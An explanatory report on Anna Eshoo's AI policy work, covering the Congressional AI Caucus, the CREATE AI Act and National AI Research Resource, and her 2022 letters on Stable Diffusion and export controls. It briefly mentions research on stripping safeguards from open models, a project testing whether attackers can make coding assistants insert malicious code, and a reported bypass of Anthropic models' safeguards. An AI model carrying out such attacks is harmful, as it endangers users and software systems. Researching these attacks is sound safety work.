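# Anna Eshoo's work on AI policy in the US Congress

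## Anna Eshoo, the Congressional AI Caucus and how its members act on policy

Anna Eshoo is a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives from January 1993 to January 2025. During her last two years in office, she co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of House members that educates colleagues about artificial intelligence (AI). In the same period, she introduced several AI bills and sat on the House AI Task Force, which House leaders set up in February 2024 to study AI legislation. In 2022, she wrote to the executive branch about AI models with dangerous uses.

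Eshoo won her seat in Congress in 1992 after ten years on the San Mateo County Board of Supervisors, and was the first woman and the first Democrat to represent the area, according to Fortune's (2023) report on her retirement announcement. Redistricting changed her district's number from the 14th to the 18th and then the 16th, but it remained a Silicon Valley district that included Palo Alto and Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters.

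Eshoo was a senior member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which deals with telecommunications, the internet, consumer protection and public health. She had helped create the original federal law on pandemic preparedness, and in 2018 she launched a Biodefense Caucus with the Republican Susan Brooks, so she was already working on engineered diseases when people began to worry that AI might help someone make one. She also wrote two bills on electronic signatures that became law, and she co-founded the Congressional Internet Caucus, which did for the web roughly what the AI Caucus does for AI. By her own count, reported in Roll Call's *Eshoo, longtime Silicon Valley lawmaker, announces plans to retire* (2023), five presidents had signed 66 of her bills.

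Eshoo came to think that Congress had been too easy on the early internet. In an interview with Axios (2023), shortly after she announced her retirement, she said that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, had "allowed for a wild west" and was among the mistakes that lawmakers needed to correct. She also wanted to protect California's own rules. The privacy bill she wrote with Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat, set a minimum that states could exceed, and she told Axios that she could not vote for a House alternative that would have severely weakened the state's privacy law.

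### What a caucus can and cannot do

The AI Caucus is a registered informal group of members, separate from the parties' official organisations in Congress, which also use the word "caucus". Eckman (2023) describes such groups in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research body. To register a group, members send the Committee on House Administration a letter with its name, purpose, officers and staff contacts, and they must register it again in every new Congress. There were five informal groups in 1971–72, and Eckman counted 820 in 2021–22.

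Registration lets a caucus use internal House mail but brings few other benefits. A caucus has no legal identity. It cannot employ anyone, occupy House office space or run a separate website, and neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private donors to support it. A few large caucuses (11 in 2021–22) can pool members' staff budgets. The others depend on the time members' own aides can spare. In the September 2024 register, Eshoo and her co-chair each listed one aide for the AI Caucus.

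The House sends each new bill to one or more committees according to subject. A committee can hold hearings on the bill, rewrite it, send it to the whole House for a vote, or take no action, which is what happens to most bills. Even if every member of the AI Caucus agreed on a bill, it would still have to go through a committee whose chair might not support it.

Members join caucuses anyway, and the reasons Eckman gives fit AI rather well. A caucus can form without legislation or a change to House rules, it can invite outside speakers, and it gives members a place to work on subjects that fall between several committees. AI is one of those subjects. When House leaders wanted a group to cover all of it, they drew the group's 24 members from 20 committees, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

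The House AI Task Force had more standing than a caucus but less power than a committee. Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced it on February 20, 2024. Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, each chose twelve members, and Jeffries chose Eshoo. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The task force was to write a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan proposals, in consultation with the committees that would handle any resulting bills.

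The Task Force met 25 times and heard from more than 100 experts, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). Its report came out on December 17, 2024, as Hakeem Jeffries's office announced in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), less than three weeks before Eshoo left Congress. Like the caucus, the Task Force could not pass or block a bill. In June 2025 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served on it, said lawmakers did not know whether there would be a second one, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). When its former heads, Lieu and Obernolte, introduced a package of more than 20 proposals based largely on its recommendations in April 2026, they had to do so as ordinary members, through the usual bill process.

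### Who led the AI Caucus

When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, led the Congressional AI Caucus, they announced that Eshoo and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, would join them as vice chairs. McNerney and Gonzalez left the House in January 2023, and Eshoo became co-chair that month. The Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2024) lists her and McCaul as the two co-chairs.

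Two members who served as vice chairs of the AI Caucus had an unusual amount of technical training. Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning while in office, according to Augusta Free Press' *Rep. Don Beyer to serve on bipartisan task force on artificial intelligence*. Obernolte, whom Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* identified as a former vice chair, is a computer engineer and video game developer with a graduate degree in AI. DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI task force* noted that Eshoo, Beyer, Obernolte and Lieu belonged to both the caucus and the Task Force. McCaul did not sit on the Task Force.

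Three of the caucus's four officers in 2026 had helped to lead it before Eshoo's departure. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), dated February, lists the four as Beyer, Obernolte, McCaul and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and they still held their posts in August. The register puts them all under one heading for chairs and co-chairs, so it does not show who ranks above whom. The caucus's web page is under Beyer's name, in keeping with the rule against separate caucus websites.

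### AI Across America and the briefings

McNerney and Gonzalez used the announcement about Eshoo and McCaul to start AI Across America, a project to support public and private efforts to bring AI education, training and research to communities around the country. The caucus would run a series of forums with SeedAI, a nonprofit policy organisation, to gather experts from different disciplines, regions and economic backgrounds. After a period of exploration, the four leaders were to announce "lines of effort and potential outputs".

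That commitment gives no number of forums and no date, so it would be hard to judge whether it was met. As evidence of demand, SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, cited a survey that he said showed Americans of all political views agreeing that the federal government should invest in a more diverse AI workforce and bring AI research and training to their communities. SeedAI had commissioned the survey from the polling firm Morning Consult, and people tend to say yes when asked whether the government should bring benefits to their community. The project is more interesting as an early sign of what Eshoo cared about. SeedAI wanted people outside the big technology centres to have local access to computers, data and experts. Eshoo's CREATE AI Act, a bill to set up a shared national pool of such resources for researchers, was a response to a similar complaint about who gets to use AI.

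Eshoo told Time in 2023 that her main focus as co-chair had been bringing in experts who could help lawmakers work out how to regulate AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, briefed members and their staff in January 2023, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, came in May. Eshoo argued that lawmakers who do not understand what AI is and how far it extends are in no position to decide on bills. She included herself among those who needed the briefings, saying that she had not come to Congress from an AI job at Google and that members had to bring people in to educate them.

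This is hard to dispute, but it leaves out that Clark and Altman, who could explain the newest models as well as almost anyone, also led companies that Congress might regulate. Eckman collected the standard complaints about caucuses, and two of them apply here, though the critics were not discussing the AI Caucus. One is that caucuses can help special interests get more attention than they deserve. The other is that a member who also has formal duties in the same field may seem to be both an advocate and a judge. Eshoo had such duties as a member of the Energy and Commerce Committee.

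Axios asked Eshoo how she could appreciate what technology entrepreneurs had done without being beholden to them. She answered that she had worked well with the companies, and that "when I didn't agree with them, I told them I didn't". She had known Eric Schmidt, later Google's chief executive, for decades, and plainly did not see such friendships as a problem. She advised her successor never to vote out of fear.

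This answers the charge that Eshoo would do what the companies wanted, but it mostly leaves open a subtler concern. Members who first learn about AI from the people selling it may adopt those people's view of which problems are important, and so have no particular disagreement to voice. The obvious remedy is to learn from a wider range of experts. The caucus's stated mission calls for experts from universities and government as well as the private sector, although both guests named by Time, Clark and Altman, came from companies. Eshoo also learned from others. She told Axios that she had worked very closely on the CREATE AI Act with Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, and she described the technology as being, for practical purposes, in the hands of the huge tech companies. This suggests that she had not simply absorbed the industry's view.

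### Bills and letters

Briefings can change what members think, but members need to pass a law to change what anyone outside Congress has to do. A member introduces a bill, a committee considers it, the full House votes on it, the Senate passes the same text and the president signs it. Congress can override a veto, but rarely does. This all has to happen within one two-year Congress. If a bill is unfinished at the end, it lapses, and a member has to reintroduce it and start the process again.

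Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Beyer and Obernolte reintroduced it in March 2025, after she had left Congress, and it had to go through the legislative process from the start. At a later committee session on ten AI bills, Lofgren credited Eshoo with the original and recalled that it had been "ready for the finish line last congress" (*Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement*).

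Republicans held the House majority throughout Eshoo's time as co-chair, and the majority decides which bills get a vote. A Democrat's AI bill had little chance without Republican support, so the bipartisan caucus was probably more useful to her than its lack of formal power would suggest.

A letter to the executive branch takes much less work than a bill. One member can write it in a day, without a committee or a vote. It asks an agency or a White House official to do something, usually with powers the official already has, and the official is free to do it, send a polite reply or ignore the letter. The letter's influence depends on the sender, who can publish it, raise the matter at a hearing or turn the request into a bill. Eshoo sent her 2022 letters, on the image generator Stable Diffusion and on AI in biology, to an administration of her own party, which presumably made officials more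 likely to consider her requests.

Although President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included a policy from the CREATE AI Act, Eshoo told Axios that her top AI priority was to see the bill signed, because a later administration could revoke an order. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### Foundation models, open models and dual use

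"Foundation model" is one of three technical terms that recur in Eshoo's bills and letters. It means an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples, since the same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write computer code. A rule for foundation models therefore applies to many products, including some the developer did not anticipate.

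The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers, and the company can refuse some requests or cut off a user who abuses the service. The developer of an open model gives up that control. It cannot recall copies, and people with modest skills can often remove its safeguards. Researchers and small companies like open models for much the same reason, since they can inspect and adapt them without permission.

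Dual-use technology has both beneficial and seriously harmful applications. People used the term long before modern AI, for things like nuclear materials and laboratory work on viruses. The usual worry about AI is that one ability serves both purposes. For example, a model that helps a biologist understand how a virus spreads might also help someone make it spread faster. A government can try to restrict who gets such a model, but that is far harder once its weights are public.

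## The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

Building a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and enormous amounts of data, which few organisations outside the biggest technology companies have. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) points out that companies produced more than 90% of the notable models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025. A university researcher who wants to check a company's claims, or to work on a problem with no obvious product, often cannot get enough computing time. To address this, Eshoo proposed the CREATE AI Act, which would have established in law a shared national pool of computing power and data called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

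### From a task force to a bill

Eshoo began by introducing a bill in 2020 to create a task force that would study how a NAIRR could operate. Congress included the bill in the annual defense act for fiscal 2021. President Trump vetoed the act for reasons unrelated to the task force, and it became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode the veto. Members often attach small bills to the defense act because it passes every year and a small bill may never get its own vote.

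The task force issued its report on January 24, 2023. It recommended creating a NAIRR and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources.

Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act as H.R. 5077 on July 28, 2023, with other leaders of the AI Caucus as co-sponsors. The bill closely followed the task force's plan. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, has the full text (*CREATE AI Act of 2023*, 2023). The bill opens with findings that access to computing and data "is often limited to very large technology companies" and that the research community is less diverse as a result.

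### How the 2023 bill would have worked

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the research at US universities, would have had one year to set up the NAIRR. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have chaired a steering subcommittee of officials from agencies involved in AI research. The subcommittee would have overseen the NAIRR, approved its operating plan, requested its budget and checked its performance at least once a year.

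NSF would also have opened a Program Management Office with at least three full-time employees. This office and the subcommittee would have held a competition to choose the Operating Entity, a nongovernmental organisation or consortium that would run the NAIRR day to day. The Operating Entity would have maintained the website where researchers apply, hired the technical staff and trained new users. The NSF office could have replaced it after a poor annual review. This arrangement is similar to NSF's usual practice of paying universities to run large facilities.

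The NAIRR would have had to offer four kinds of resource:

- computing power, including commercial cloud services and a controlled way to send requests to AI models
- data, including a commons where researchers could share datasets, code and models
- teaching materials, training and technical help
- testbeds, which are facilities for measuring and testing AI systems

Researchers, teachers and students in the United States could have applied to use the resource if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research centre or a small business with federal funding. A start-up funded only by venture capital would not have qualified unless officials added a new category. The bill excluded anyone working for certain foreign governments, including China's. It required a free tier and let the Operating Entity charge for use beyond it.

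The bill's most important clause for AI safety would have reserved a "significant percentage" of each year's computing for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security or trustworthiness, and given them priority whenever demand exceeded supply. Eshoo had argued in 2022 that wider access to computing would lead to fewer unsafe releases.

The clause is weaker than it looks because it gives no number and its list of topics ends with any other topic that shows a project is in the public interest. Read literally, that could cover research on crop diseases or cancer. Officials could have relied on the clause to support a lot of safety research, but they could also have met it with almost any other worthwhile work.

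### The pilot begins and the bill dies

Without waiting for Congress, President Biden issued an order in October 2023 that gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot with other agencies, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024, and its private partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Antypas (2024), the NSF official responsible for research computing, reported in the talk *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* that the first call for proposals drew more than 150 submissions.

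The House Science Committee approved H.R. 5077 on September 11, 2024. Technology companies and trade groups pushed for a full House vote, but House leaders did not schedule one before that Congress ended.

Congress never voted the CREATE AI Act down, so the reasons it didn't pass are partly a guess. Few working weeks remained after the November election, and the majority had little to gain from using them on a bill by a retiring member of the minority. The bill was also left out of that year's defense act, although the task force bill had passed that way in 2020.

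### The later versions

Obernolte and Beyer introduced the next version, H.R. 2385, on March 26, 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) kept nearly all of the structure in Eshoo's version. It dropped the words "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" from the list of purposes, along with a reference to groups historically underrepresented in science, and cut most mentions of civil rights. It also allowed the NAIRR to accept private donations of cash, services and property. LegiScan's tracking page, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), lists 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats.

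Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a much shorter bill, S. 4441, on April 29, 2026. This bill, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), sets a one-year deadline and provides for an office at NSF, but it does not include a steering subcommittee or reserve computing for safety.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee took up H.R. 2385 and replaced its whole text with a substitute from Obernolte. It added one amendment, by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) only encourages making the NAIRR's resources open source and able to work across platforms. The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0.

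A comparison of the four texts shows that Obernolte's substitute went well beyond the "conforming and technical changes" that the House Science Committee described.

| | House, 2023 | House, 2025 | Senate, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must set up the NAIRR | Within a year | Within a year | Within a year | Only if its director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
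| Who oversees it | Steering subcommittee and NSF office | Steering subcommittee and NSF office | NSF office | NSF director |
| Outside operator | Required | Required | As needed | Optional |
| Testing and benchmarking AI as a purpose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computing reserved for safety, ethics and similar work | "Significant percentage" | "Significant percentage" | None | None |
| Free tier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

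The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) does not define success or set a deadline for the director to decide whether it has been achieved, so a future director who disliked the NAIRR could avoid ever making the finding. This may not matter much at present, because NSF announced in September 2026 that the pilot had demonstrated both demand and impact, and it would be odd for the agency now to find otherwise.

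Some of the substitute's other wording could cause trouble. NSF must set policies on ethics, privacy, safety and civil rights "pursuant to section 5603", but that section instead covers eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security. The reference looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. The substitute also bars any institution that operates "within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Several American universities have campuses there, and their researchers in the United States could lose access if the provision is read literally.

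Some of the cuts to Eshoo's bill seem reasonable. When she wrote it, no NAIRR existed, so she had to specify who would build it. By 2026 NSF had been running one for more than two years, and a steering subcommittee of agencies might mostly have slowed it down. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the shorter bill as a way to get beyond the pilot phase. NSF's progress explains the loss of the steering subcommittee fairly well, but not why the committee also dropped the testing purpose and the reserved computing, which would have been just as easy to apply to an existing programme.

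LegiScan listed the June committee vote as the CREATE AI Act's latest action in early September 2026, and no reports of a floor vote had appeared by early December. The bill will lapse for a second time unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### A safety project under each version

Suppose a university group wants to find out how easily people can strip the safeguards from open models. It plans to retrain 20 models in various ways and test each one with dangerous requests. The work needs 20,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), which the department cannot afford.

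The group could already apply to the pilot. A full request requires a three-page proposal, while a smaller "start-up" request requires only a short description and gets an answer within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* says projects should finish within 12 months and make their results public as far as possible. The publication rule is slightly awkward for this group, which might not want to publish its most effective methods.

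Under Eshoo's 2023 bill, the group would have applied to the Operating Entity and gone through a review covering ethics and safety. If there were too many applicants, the subject of its research would have counted in its favour, and it could have used the reserved computing. It could also have asked for help getting access to a testbed. The 2025 bill would have treated the group the same way.

Under the Senate bill, the group could still apply for free computing time, but NSF would not have to favor safety projects over others. The House substitute is similar, except that the group would have to wait for the director to declare the pilot a success, and its university could not have operations in China.

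All this matters because there has not been enough computing for everyone. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the pilot had received over 600 requests and approved about 350 projects. Some of the remaining requests may have been waiting for a decision, but the gap is large enough that priority would have been useful.

NSF has supported this sort of work without being legally required to. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into output that looked normal. Another project, at Northeastern University, gives researchers a way to examine the internal computations of large language models.

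It is less certain that NSF will keep doing so. In April 2025 it began terminating grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, including some for research on detecting deepfakes, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). An agency can change its priorities quickly when they are set only by its own policy. A share reserved by law, even a vaguely defined one, would have given safety researchers something to appeal to.

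### What the pilot has supplied

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026. At that time, NSF counted over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. Earlier that year, it had reported 6,000 students and 13 partner agencies.

Computing is harder to total, because the sources count different machines at different times. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the systems contributing to the pilot had the capacity of roughly 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that leading companies were then buying. In January 2024, when the pilot opened, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta alone would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. CSET estimated that the projects were allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total, around ten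 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

NSF later paid for more chips for the Delta and DeltaAI systems at the University of Illinois. These now provide pilot projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That is about 300 A100s running around the clock, which would serve one department well but is not much for a country.

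The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF has begun to make it permanent. In September it announced an Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with a partner in Texas. Although no CREATE AI Act has passed, the center will do much of what Eshoo intended for the Operating Entity, such as running the portal and helping users. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, far less than the $55–65 million a year that the task force expected such an operator to need.

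NSF has also announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which somewhat resembles CalCompute, the public computing cluster that California legislators have pursued. Industry spends far more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $52 billion of capital investments in 2024, much of it for data centres and servers, which is 20 times the task force's six-year budget.

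### Objections to the plan

The most practical objection to the CREATE AI Act is that it guarantees no money. Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it through a separate spending law each year. None of the four texts specifies an amount, and Eshoo's made the NAIRR's resources "subject to the availability of appropriations". NSF could therefore have a legal duty to run a NAIRR and almost no money to do so. The risk is real, since the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF by 54%, to $3.9 billion, including substantial cuts to AI programmes, according to the AAU, an association of research universities.

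Supporters can reply that a law would still make the NAIRR harder to abolish, which was Eshoo's own argument for preferring a law to an executive order. Events have only partly supported that argument, since the pilot outlived Biden's order and NSF is now expanding it. So far the NAIRR has depended more on a willing agency than on a law. A law could matter more if the agency became unwilling. Eshoo's version would then help most, because it sets a deadline and requires an operator, while the June 2026 substitute would help least, because it leaves the decision to the agency.

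The NAIRR could also become dependent on the companies whose dominance it is supposed to offset. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research organisations often critical of the industry, argued in 2021 that building it on commercial cloud services would entrench the big technology companies. The pilot relies heavily on gifts. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised one million H100 hours, enough for 50 projects like the one imagined above. A company can stop giving, or choose gifts that get researchers used to its products. The problem is most serious for safety researchers, who may be testing a model made by the company that donated their computing time.

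NSF's defence is that public money and private technology together achieve more than either could alone. That is probably right for most users, since a biologist who needs a month of computing has little reason to care who donated it. The sensible way to protect safety researchers is to give them time on publicly funded machines such as DeltaAI, but none of the bills requires this. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council among the supporters, which suggests that its members, including some of the largest technology companies, do not expect the NAIRR to threaten their position.

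Given the figures above, they are right not to. The NAIRR is far too small for universities to train models that rival the companies' best, and even the full $2.6 billion would not have changed that. But much useful research does not require training a leading model. The group testing safeguards only needs to alter and run existing models, and 20,000 GPU hours is enough for a lot of that work. The same is true of much research on how models function internally, so the NAIRR can still let more people examine AI systems.

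## The 2022 letters on Stable Diffusion and on AI in biology

Ten months before she introduced the CREATE AI Act, Eshoo asked the White House to act against Stable Diffusion, an AI model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Stability AI, a London start-up, had released the model on August 22, 2022, including its weights, for anyone to download. CSET pointed out the next month that it was small enough to run at home on fairly cheap hardware.

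OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did much the same job as Stable Diffusion, but it was a closed model with filters that rejected sexual and violent requests. OpenAI used a test period to improve those filters before opening the service to everyone (Law, 2023, *The coming AI 'culture war'*). Stability AI also ran an online service but, unlike OpenAI, gave its model away.

Stability AI was one of several organisations involved in developing Stable Diffusion. Its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to a federal agency, attributes version 1.0 to CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, and version 1.5 to the company Runway. Stability AI says it took exclusive control of development in late 2022, starting with version 2.0. By 2024 it had good reason to stress this, since the early versions had drawn most of the criticism. Eshoo named only Stability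 AI, which had announced the August 2022 release as its own.

### What Eshoo argued

Eshoo addressed her letter to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Alondra Nelson, who was leading the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a critical post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, dates her call to September 22, 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release.

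Eshoo first argued, in the text that Vote Smart reproduces, that Stability AI "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model, which they did at once. In chat rooms, users posted generated pictures of badly beaten Asian women, and on the message board 4chan they collected threads of generated pornography, some of it depicting real people. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, had told users who wanted offensive images to make them on their own graphics chips, and then told them which chips would work. Eshoo took this as instructions for misuse. She thought people had probably also made sexual images of minors, but admitted that no one could know how many because the model ran on private machines.

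Eshoo thought Stable Diffusion's safeguards were inadequate. It came with a filter for undesirable images and a licence that did not permit illegal content, but anyone could get around the filter by using the open code, and Stability AI could not see what its users were doing. She also suspected a commercial motive, since the company was reportedly in talks to raise money, and she wrote that those who openly release unsafe models should not benefit from their carelessness.

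Eshoo then compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can produce electricity or "horrible atrocities". The government already used export controls on some dual-use technical data, so she urged Sullivan and Nelson to look into using them on unsafe AI models. She wanted them to use any authority they had and to brief her office on any further powers they might need.

Eshoo praised Stability AI's aim of spreading access to AI and proposed her own way to achieve it, the public research resource that became the NAIRR. She thought this resource would reduce the incentive to release unsafe models. The proposal was the weakest part of the letter, because a pool of computing for approved researchers would have helped people studying image generators but done little for the artists, hobbyists and start-ups who were downloading Stable Diffusion.

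### Whether export controls could have worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules for dual-use technology. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, those rules do not cover unclassified software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, which Eshoo objected to, therefore also removes them from export controls.

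The government can narrow this gap. Some encryption software stays under the rules even after publication, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun files are a fairly close precedent, since the worry there is also what people will make at home with a download. The Bureau could have acted on Eshoo's idea by writing a new rule with a similar exception for certain AI models.

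Even a new rule would have had trouble with Stable Diffusion in particular. US export law mostly applies to things that are in the United States or come from it, and a German university group and a London company were behind the first version. By September, a rule would also have come too late, because people already had copies.

Export controls also fit the harms poorly for a more basic reason. They restrict what goes abroad or to foreign persons, but most of the abuses in Eshoo's letter could happen entirely inside the United States. For example, an American could download an American model and use it to make fake pornography of a neighbour without exporting anything. Eshoo would have needed a different kind of law to address abuses like this.

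### What the government did later

Sullivan and Nelson may have answered Eshoo privately, but the Biden administration did not put export controls on open models. When it wrote a rule for model weights in its last week in office, it deliberately excluded open models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a list of close allies. No open model was known to have passed that threshold at the time, and the Bureau judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

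The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because no one has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Bureau's main concerns were weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. A model like Stable Diffusion would have fallen far below the threshold even if it had been closed.

The rule never had any practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department under President Trump said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found the rule still legally in effect because the department had only announced its repeal. The Bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote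 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips.

Between the announcement and the repeal, the Commerce Department used export controls on AI models far more aggressively than Biden's rule would have. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

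Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

The Commerce Department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found both uses new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which it would hardly need if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

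Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that private letters of this kind are a fairly common way to stop particular chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

Four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, the former heads of the House AI Task Force, asked Commerce what legal authority and technical evidence it had relied on for its frontier AI export controls, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. Eshoo had asked Sullivan and Nelson a similar question about legal powers in 2022, but she wanted the government to find powers it could use, while the four members were worried about how much power it had just claimed.

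The directive took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to its models and could turn them off. No company could have done that with Stable Diffusion. Commerce might be able to send a similar letter before an open release, while the weights are still private and so covered by the export rules. But it would have to learn of the release in time, and the developer would have strong grounds to sue.

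### The case against Eshoo's letter

Ryan Khurana, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation post, thought Eshoo had picked the wrong target. He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish the person who commits a crime with one, not the tool's maker, unless the maker intended the harm. Photoshop can produce grotesque images too, he wrote, and few people want gatekeepers for the whole internet because some websites are vile. He added that the First Amendment protects much offensive and pornographic speech.

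He also feared that restrictions would leave AI to a few rich companies. Developers had used Stable Diffusion to rebuild many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost, and he thought the days when "whoever owns the most compute wins at AI" were ending. Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company. Such companies gain from cheap open models, so he was not a neutral judge of how onerous a restriction would be, though that doesn't make him wrong.

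His forecast about computing has not held up well. By 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security was attributing the weakness of open models partly to the smaller amount of computing behind them. But his worry about concentration was reasonable, and Eshoo shared it.

Stability AI itself soon gave a reason to doubt the comparison with Photoshop. When it released version 2.0 in November 2022, it cleaned the training data to make the model worse at producing sexual images. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that Mostaque told users the company could allow images of children or pornographic images, but that allowing both would be a disaster. Some users called the change censorship, but it showed that a model's developer, unlike the maker of a photo editor, decides what the model learns to depict, and that the developer could remove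 some of the danger without keeping the model closed.

Version 2.0 did not affect existing copies of earlier versions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a huge image collection that Stable Diffusion's developers drew training data from, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Eshoo had warned about what people would make with the model but had not mentioned its training data. According to Axios (2024), David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who advised on policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, still had not taken down versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

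Federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in May 2024 with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. The case supports Khurana's argument, since prosecutors used existing law and needed no new rule about models. But investigators learned of the man because a social media company reported his account. Someone who makes such images at home and never shares them is much harder to find, which was Eshoo's point about private machines. A judge later dismissed the charge of private possession on First Amendment grounds, and the government appealed, so punishing the user may also have legal limits.

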